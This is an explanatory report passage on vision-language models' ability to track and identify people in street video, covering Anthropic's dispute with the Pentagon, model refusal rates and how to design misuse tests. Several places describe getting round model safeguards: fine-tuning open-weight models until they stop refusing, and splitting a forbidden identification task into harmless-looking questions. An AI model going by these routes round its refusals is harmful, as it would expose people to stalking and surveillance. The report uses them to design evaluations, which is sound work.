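A customer as powerful as the US government can also demand different terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security work but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare" in its contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared its model Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

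Anthropic challenged the decision, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk and that one of the three judges dissented. According to the opinion, which Bot Mutiny quotes, the risk came from letting the department and its contractors continue to build Claude into the department's computer systems. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

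The appeal depended on procurement law and didn't settle which kinds of mass surveillance are legal. The company's terms add the most protection where the law sets the fewest limits. If Judge Lewis is right, police can search a month of plate records without a warrant, and "any lawful use" would allow a model to help. Anthropic's clause might not, depending on how much tracking counts as mass surveillance.

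The government has a reasonable argument too. Voters can remove a government that spies on them, but not a supplier that decides which lawful operations the military may run. An army would also be unwise to depend on software that its maker might restrict during an operation. These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons for a formal blacklisting, which also limits what the department's contractors can use.

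On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, other suppliers will know that they can lose the Pentagon's business by banning mass surveillance.

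### What refusals can and can't stop

Companies also train their models to refuse. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-4V (2023), the safety report published with the model, that GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in pictures. A 98% refusal rate alone gives little protection, because someone who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer if the refusals were independent. But OpenAI also reported reducing the model's accuracy at naming people to zero, so those answers should have been wrong.

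Those figures are three years old and concern names. Anthropic's 2025 system cards report how often a model responds safely to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, across many topics. These overall rates can look excellent even if the model does badly on surveillance, because surveillance is a small part of the total.

Refusing to name people also doesn't prevent most of the other tasks. GPT-4o named no celebrities in one test but still compared faces in another. If an operator already has named photographs, a correct match supplies the name. Many other requests look innocent individually. A blind user, for example, might also ask what somebody is wearing. A company could look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests, such as thousands of street frames an hour, but a system card that scores single answers wouldn't measure such monitoring.

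### Models that anyone can download

All of these controls require users to access the model through the company. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the model and runs it on their own computers, so the developer can't see the requests, close the account or withdraw the model later. The user can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Some licences forbid surveillance, but the developer is unlikely to find out about a breach.

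If a company cuts off a police department, the department can switch to an open model, though it would probably lose some accuracy. Individuals can do the same, including a stalker whom a commercial service has banned. The VESSI and office tests showed that open models are already good enough for this to matter.

The law still applies to whoever uses a downloaded model. The AI Act exempts some open-source software, but not if it is used for banned practices or in high-risk systems, so a police force in Europe gains no legal advantage by downloading its model. Enforcement is harder, though, because a regulator has to find out what the force is running on its own computers and can't ask a supplier for records. Company rules are therefore most useful against customers who want the best commercial models and have something to lose.

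## How should tests of these capabilities be designed?

A test is worth running if its result could change a decision, such as whether a company releases a model, a city buys a system or a university publishes footage. Different decisions need different tests, so evaluators should identify the decision before choosing the test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to draft NIST guidance in which evaluators likewise set an objective before choosing a benchmark.

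| Decision | Main question | Most useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | What could a misuser do with it that they can't do already? | Gain over the best existing tools |
| Buy a system | How often will it be wrong on these cameras, and about whom? | Right and wrong results per day, by group, and the cost of each right one |
| Publish altered footage | Who could still recognise the people in it? | Share of people whom a retrained attacker can match or name |

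A researcher couldn't answer any of these questions using GPT-4.1's score of 92.3% on four-picture questions, but the score could help them decide whether a larger test is worth the money.

### Who is searching, and with what?

The most detailed official guidance on testing for misuse is a draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and abusive imagery and doesn't mention surveillance, but its method can also be applied to street video. Testers begin with a "threat profile" describing who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help, and what harm would follow. For street video, the profile should also state what footage the would-be misuser has and how much they can spend.

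These details can reverse the conclusion. A person stalking a former partner has plenty of photographs of them, access to a few cameras and perhaps $50. The stalker already knows the former partner's name and wants to know where and when to find them. An interior ministry has thousands of cameras, a national collection of identity photographs and its own engineers. A model that matches faces slightly better than existing software helps the ministry little, because it can buy that software, but might help the stalker a lot. If the model refuses such requests, that could stop the stalker but would hardly slow the ministry, which can run an open model.

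The goal has to be something testers can score, such as "find at least 80% of this person's appearances in Tuesday's footage within four hours", rather than something as vague as "track a person".

A weak result is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a strong one. The institute recommends that they improve the model's performance by adjusting instructions, adding software or fine-tuning, and that they allow for any remaining gap between their resources and an attacker's. A company that gets a poor score after one afternoon of testing learns very little about what a ministry could do with six months to adapt the model.

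### Test each step, then the whole chain

Suppose a system has to name the person who was walking with a courier. It must find the courier (90% success rate), match the courier at the next camera (70%), pick out the companion (60%) and name the companion (50%). If the errors are independent, it completes all four steps 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 19% of the time.

In practice, a dark or distant picture makes every step harder. Suppose half the clips are clear, with success rates of 100%, 90%, 80% and 80% for the four steps, and half are poor, with rates of 80%, 50%, 40% and 20%. The average for each step is the same as before, but the system completes the job on 58% of the clear clips and 3% of the poor ones, or 30% overall. Multiplying the averages would give 19%, which underestimates the overall rate by more than a third.

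They also would not show what a system does after a mistake. A system that stops when it loses the courier and one that carries on with a different cyclist have both failed, but only the second could name a stranger's friend and lead police to the wrong home.

Testing the steps separately is still useful because it takes fewer resources and shows which steps the model fails. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that poor performance on one step can be strong evidence that a model will fail at the whole task. That holds if the misuser has no other tool for that step, but a VLM that can't match people across cameras is still useful to somebody who has a specialist matching model.

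### The gain over existing tools

The institute's guidance covers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Measuring it for street video requires comparing at least four setups: the VLM alone, a specialist system alone, the two together, and trained people using ordinary tools such as a video player and a search engine.

Suppose people using ordinary tools can identify 20 of 100 test subjects. The VLM identifies 35, the specialist system 60, and the two together 66. A police force that already has the specialist system can identify 6 more people by adding the VLM. A stalker who can't get the specialist system can identify 15 more by switching from ordinary tools to the VLM. A headline that the combined system "identifies two thirds of strangers" would be accurate but would leave out both of these gains.

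The specialist model used for comparison also has to be strong. On one face test, BLIP-2 added nearly 13 points to AdaFace's score, but less than three to the score of the better of the two specialists. Li and Gong's re-ranking results would have looked far more impressive if they had not included an ordinary re-ranking method for comparison.

A VLM could make misuse much more common without improving accuracy, if it let one untrained person do in ten minutes what used to take an analyst a day. The institute therefore asks testers to consider scale, frequency and cost. It also describes "uplift studies", in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. These are expensive, but testing people and models separately makes it hard to estimate what they will achieve together. GPT-4o, for instance, became a much worse check on AdaFace when it was shown AdaFace's verdict, and people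 may react in the same way.

Testers who look only at marginal risk can miss a large cumulative improvement. If each of five releases improves on the one before by 8%, every company can say that its own model added little, yet the total improvement is 47%. Testers can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026.

### Searching for people who aren't there

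NIST has tested face recognition for many years, and its search tests are a good model for tests on street video. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which software searches a gallery of 349,746 people using 858,098 other photographs. Only some of the people in those photographs are in the gallery. For people who are not in it, NIST measures how often a search returns anyone with a score above a threshold (the false positive identification rate). For people who are in it, NIST measures how often a search fails to return the right person above the threshold.

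Many of the VLM tests described earlier include no searches for people who are absent from the gallery. A test for a real deployment should include many such searches. It should also repeat the search with galleries of several sizes, because accuracy with four pictures is a poor predictor of accuracy with thousands.

Whether a threshold matters depends on how people will use the results. NIST considers a ranked list without a threshold appropriate for investigations, where somebody reviews the top candidates, and a strict threshold appropriate for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft. The same system can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In tests of searches, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. An investigator might still find the right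 person in such a list, but an automatic alert system would either miss that person or also produce many false alerts.

Testers should choose the threshold on one set of footage and then keep it fixed when testing on footage from new cameras and cities. Choosing the best threshold for each city afterwards would give the system information it won't have in use. Systems also tend to fail in new places, as the transfers between the Market-1501 and CUHK03 datasets showed.

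Tests should report separate results for crowds, darkness and changes of clothes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three cities, three levels of crowding, day and night, and same or changed clothes make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 conditions. With 3,000 comparisons in each, the test would need 108,000 comparisons. A city buying a system for a football ground could reasonably leave out the conditions with empty streets.

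### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose a system compares 3,000 pairs of different people and makes no false matches. A system whose actual false match rate is 0.1% would get the same result about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the test rules out rates much above 0.1% at 95% confidence but doesn't show that the rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in n independent comparisons, its error rate is probably below 3/n.

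A false match rate of 0.1% is a loose standard for face recognition. Biometric Update gives NIST's default rate in tests of face pairs as one in a million. Confirming that rate would take three million comparisons without an error, and VLM studies use far fewer. In Öztürk and colleagues' sample from IJB-C, only 670 comparisons were between people in the African group, and some of those showed the same person twice. At a rate of 0.1%, a model would make less than one false match among them on average. Only four of the eight usable models gave scores fine enough to set a threshold that strict.

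Pairs that share a person aren't independent. Seventy-eight actors make 3,003 pairs, but one actor with a very ordinary face affects 77 of those pairs. Three thousand independent pairs would require 6,000 people. A smaller test can still be useful if the researchers calculate the uncertainty by resampling people rather than pairs.

Measuring an error rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the false match rate to within about 30%, testers need to observe roughly 43 false matches. At a rate of 0.1%, that means about 43,000 independent comparisons.

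NIST's own first test of VLMs on video shows how easily a sample can be too small. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) sets out 3,000 trials. In each one, a model sees three frames from a scripted video and answers whether they show a public safety event. The scoring assumes that events are real 1% of the time and that a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a missed event. After some rearranging, the score is

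cost = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

where lower is better. A model that always answers no misses everything, raises no false alarms and scores 1. To beat it, a model needs a false alarm rate below about 0.05%. Even if nearly all of the 3,000 trials showed no event, a single false alarm would add 0.66 to the score. If half of them showed no event, it would add 1.32, and the model would do worse than one that always says no.

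A model with no false alarms in the test could still have an actual false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would add almost 2. NIST plans to estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating the score on many random resamples of the same trials. But if the trials contain no false alarms, neither will any resample, so the method would show no uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, which matters most.

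The weights also depend on whose decision the test informs. NIST's choice protects dispatchers from too many useless alerts. If a city considered a missed fire 20 times worse than a useless alert, the reverse of NIST's ratio, the weight of 1,980 would fall to about 5.

### Results for each group

An average can hide a very high error rate for one group. NIST reports results separately for men and women born in each of four regions (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe) and applies one threshold to all eight groups, as real systems usually do.

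In one of NIST's examples, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women, and the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so large gaps aren't inevitable.

These ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, because a person is most likely to be mistaken for somebody of the same sex and a similar background. NIST's gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches happen within a group, adjusting for group size turns the 200 into about 60 and the 19 into about 50. The software would then be about as likely to confuse two East Asian women as two West African women, even though the unadjusted ratios differ tenfold. For this reason, NIST warns that its rates don't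 carry over to other galleries. A city should therefore ask for the false match rate per comparison within each group and work out what it implies for its own watchlist.

The sample-size problem applies to each group separately. A test with 3,000 comparisons spread evenly across eight groups has 375 in each, and finding no errors in 375 comparisons is still consistent with a true error rate of 0.8%.

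### Scoring silence, refusals and cost

Testers should separately record right answers, wrong answers, abstentions because the evidence is poor, and refusals because of the model's training. Leaving out abstentions can make a model that almost never answers look better than humans, as the study of 508 personal videos showed.

Counting right answers per 100 attempts rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention. One alternative is to give one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention, and minus c for a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). If a wrong name does as much harm as four right names do good, c is 4 and the threshold is 80%. For a name that could lead to an arrest, c should probably be much higher.

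A model may refuse a task it is able to do, so refusals need separate runs. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product. Runs without safeguards measure what someone could do after stealing the model, fine-tuning it or downloading its weights. To measure what an ordinary customer could do, testers should leave the safeguards on and score whether the customer finishes the job, because people can often break a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions. They should also count refusals of legitimate requests, such as finding the faces that need blurring.

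Cost per correct result combines the costs of computing and checking. Suppose system A costs $100 to run and returns 10 right and 490 wrong matches, while system B costs $400 and returns 9 right and 11 wrong ones. If each match costs $1 to check, A costs ($100 + $500)/10 = $60 per right match and B costs ($400 + $20)/9, or about $47, so B is cheaper overall despite costing more to run. But somebody who doesn't care about false accusations won't pay for checking, and would spend only $10 per right match with A. A misuse test should therefore report the cost per right match both with and without checking.

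### Footage of people who never agreed

The Duke MTMC dataset shows what can go wrong. It contains more than 14 hours of synchronised surveillance video that researchers recorded on Duke University's campus in 2014, according to *Duke MTMC Dataset*. Researchers in the United States, China, Australia, Britain and elsewhere downloaded it between 2016 and 2019 to test person re-identification, according to Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). Of the citations the newspaper lists as verified, 143, or nearly 48%, were in papers from China. After an outcry in 2019, the dataset's author took it down and apologised to the people in it, saying its purpose had been to study how objects move in video.

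Researchers kept using the dataset after it was withdrawn. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) cites a count of more than 135 papers that did so, 116 of them through derived datasets. Other researchers had made these by cutting the video into pictures of individual pedestrians, and had shared them separately.

One such derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, supplies all 702 questions about ordinary colour pictures in MMReID-Bench, which Li and colleagues published six years after the withdrawal. GPT-4.1's score of 92.3%, the most quotable result about VLMs and re-identification, was therefore measured on footage of students whom the original dataset's author had apologised for recording. The score is still informative, and ignoring it would not help the students. But each new benchmark built on the data gives other researchers another reason to keep copies.

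In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite DukeMTMC or two face datasets, one of which is LFW, also used in several of the face tests described earlier. They argue that creators have to look after a dataset for as long as people use it, because derivatives appear and technology changes after its release. For example, a photograph that was hard to search in 2007 may be easy to search now, which no ethics review at the time could have fully allowed for.

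Video from a public street has the same problem even if it is already online. EgoGroups takes its clips from YouTube walking tours in 128 cities. The people who filmed them chose to publish them, but the passers-by probably had no say. Models are tested only on whether they can tell who is together, which does less harm than naming people, but footage of families is still being used to test whether models can detect families.

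### Actors and computer-generated people

Consenting actors are well suited to these tests because they can agree in advance to face matching, change their clothes on request and tell the researchers who they came with. This makes the correct answers more certain than annotation does. In EgoGroups, annotators who reviewed the detailed labels agreed with one another about 92% of the time, so the correct grouping was sometimes a matter of opinion.

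The consent form has to name the uses, since an actor who agrees to appear in a crowd hasn't agreed to let a model guess their religion. It should also let actors withdraw later. Researchers can keep that promise only if they never hand out copies of the video.

Actors are not a random sample. Volunteers may be younger and more comfortable on camera, and strangers told to act like a family may stand differently from a real one. Researchers can recruit real families and groups of friends and let them shop or talk without a script. They also need a closed site, so that they don't film passers-by who haven't consented.

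Tests with computer-generated people are better for finding out why a system fails than for predicting how often it will. They don't require anyone's consent, and they let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the coat or the distance from the camera. But they may be too easy. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 made 3 mistakes on 856 questions about generated people and 54 on 702 questions about real ones. The datasets differ in other ways, but a city that relied on the first figure could greatly underestimate how many errors to expect.

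Tests with actors can also replace a harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same skills, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls a safe proxy. To test whether a model can sort people by belief, evaluators could have actors wear the badges of invented clubs instead of religious dress. The proxy should be at least as easy as the real task. A model that can't find a large, clear badge will probably fail with smaller ones, but failing to find a tiny badge wouldn't show whether the model could find headscarves.

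### Keeping the test out of the training data

If the test pictures were in a model's training data, the model may have memorized the answers. The risk is especially high with public benchmarks, and developers of commercial models rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to check. Footage filmed after a model's training ended avoids the problem for that model, but later models may be trained on it.

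In NIST's new programme, described in its *AITE Overview*, an organisation provides a dataset that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST runs the test. The public safety test described above is one of the first three. This arrangement also suits footage that shouldn't be shared for ethical reasons. NIST has cautioned that results on so few datasets don't predict performance in all real-world uses, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

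When test images are kept secret, outsiders can't check the labels and have to trust the organization holding them. Secrecy also doesn't settle whether that organization should have the images at all. For a 2019 study, NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from operational databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. None came from social media or surveillance video. No team of actors could match that scale, but few of the people photographed can have expected their pictures to be used as test data.

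Researchers testing surveillance capabilities should publish the threat profile, the conditions, the number of people, the error rates with their uncertainty, and the results for each group. They should withhold the footage, the actors' names, and any instructions or software that made the system work better. An independent auditor can check the withheld material under a confidentiality agreement. If the researchers find a way around a model's refusals, they should tell the developer before anyone else.

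### A complete test plan

In this plan, a company is deciding whether to let people download the weights of a new VLM. It is worried that a private security firm might use the model to find out who attended a small protest. The dollar amounts are assumptions.

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Actor and goal | An employee without engineering skills tries to name nine protesters and the people they came with |
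| Footage and budget | 20 cameras at each site, four hours of work and $100 of computing |
| Sites | Three closed sites that no tested model has seen, with sparse, moderate and crowded periods by day and night |
| People | 648 consenting adults, 81 in each of eight groups by sex and self-described ethnicity, filmed on two days a week apart |
| Clothes | Half the actors change outfits for the second day |
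| Names | Invented names on a closed set of made-up web pages, with photographs of half the actors |
| Gallery | Those photographs, plus computer-generated people up to a total of 100,000 |
| Separate tests | Matching across cameras and days, grouping, naming, and sorting by an invented campaign badge |
| Whole chain | 12 staged protests, with 60 trained operators |
| Comparison | Each operator works with ordinary tools, with specialist tools added, with the VLM added, and with both, on four different protests in random order |
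| Refusals | Operators use a version that doesn't refuse, and a separate team tries to complete the job with the normal version |
| Results | Right, wrong, abstained and refused, at thresholds fixed beforehand, by group, with cost per right name |

The company also writes down its decision rule before filming starts. It will release the weights only if the VLM meets two conditions. First, the VLM must add less than 10 percentage points to the share of people that operators name correctly with specialist tools, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Second, it must not cut the cost per correct name by more than half. If the model fails either condition, the company can still offer it through its own service, provided the results with refusals are good enough.

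Sixty operators are about enough for that rule. If the standard deviation of the gain across operators is 20 points, the average gain will have a margin of error of about 5 points (1.96 × 20/√60). The measured gain would therefore have to be below 5 points to pass. The real margin is wider because there are only 12 protests and some will be easier than others.

The plan is weaker on rare errors. Each group of 81 people makes 3,240 pairs, so finding no false matches in a group would show a false match rate below roughly 0.1% at best, since the pairs aren't independent. The 324 actors missing from the gallery allow one independent search each, which can't show a false positive rate below about 1% per search. That is enough to judge what a security firm could do with a list of candidates to check by hand, but far too little for a city that wants automatic alerts on a million passers-by.

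Several design choices make the task easier than it would be in real life. The web pages are few and tidy, and generated faces may be easy to rule out. This is acceptable for this decision, since a model that fails here would probably fail on a real street. A high score wouldn't prove that the model is dangerous, but it would justify a harder test.

At $200 a day for each actor and $400 for each operator, the fees come to about $307,000, excluding filming and staff costs. That is expensive for a university but a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. A cheaper first stage would run only the separate tests, with 100 actors. If the VLM added nothing to the specialist at any step, the company could reasonably stop there, provided it had also checked whether the VLM saved the operators time.

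### Do such benchmarks help to build what they measure?

One objection to benchmarks is that they give developers a target, and often training data as well. DukeMTMC is good evidence for this. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, points out that the dataset's makers had not intended it for face recognition, yet it became popular for re-identification after somebody made a convenient derivative. The centre also objects to what people used the data for, which better consent would not have prevented. Some benchmarks are explicitly intended to improve models. Li and colleagues hope that MMReID-Bench will help researchers develop stronger models for re-identifying people.

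Without tests, a city has to rely on a salesperson's demonstration, and a company has to guess what its model can do. Models can develop these capabilities whether or not anyone tests for them. Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained to search for objects had learned to match people, which nobody would have known without their test. The test also showed which safeguards worked.

How much a benchmark helps developers depends on its form. Developers can train a better tracker directly on a public dataset with thousands of labelled people, whereas a sealed test gives them only a few error rates. They could still use those rates to pick the best of ten submitted versions. The host can limit this by allowing each developer one or two attempts a year and rounding the scores. It could also refuse to publish a ranking, though that would make it harder for buyers to compare products.

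The objection is therefore strong against releasing new footage for training and testing person search, especially since specialist researchers already have plenty, but much weaker against a sealed test that a company or city has agreed to act on. If nobody has agreed to act on the result, researchers should not build the test, because it would probably mainly benefit the developers whose systems it measures.
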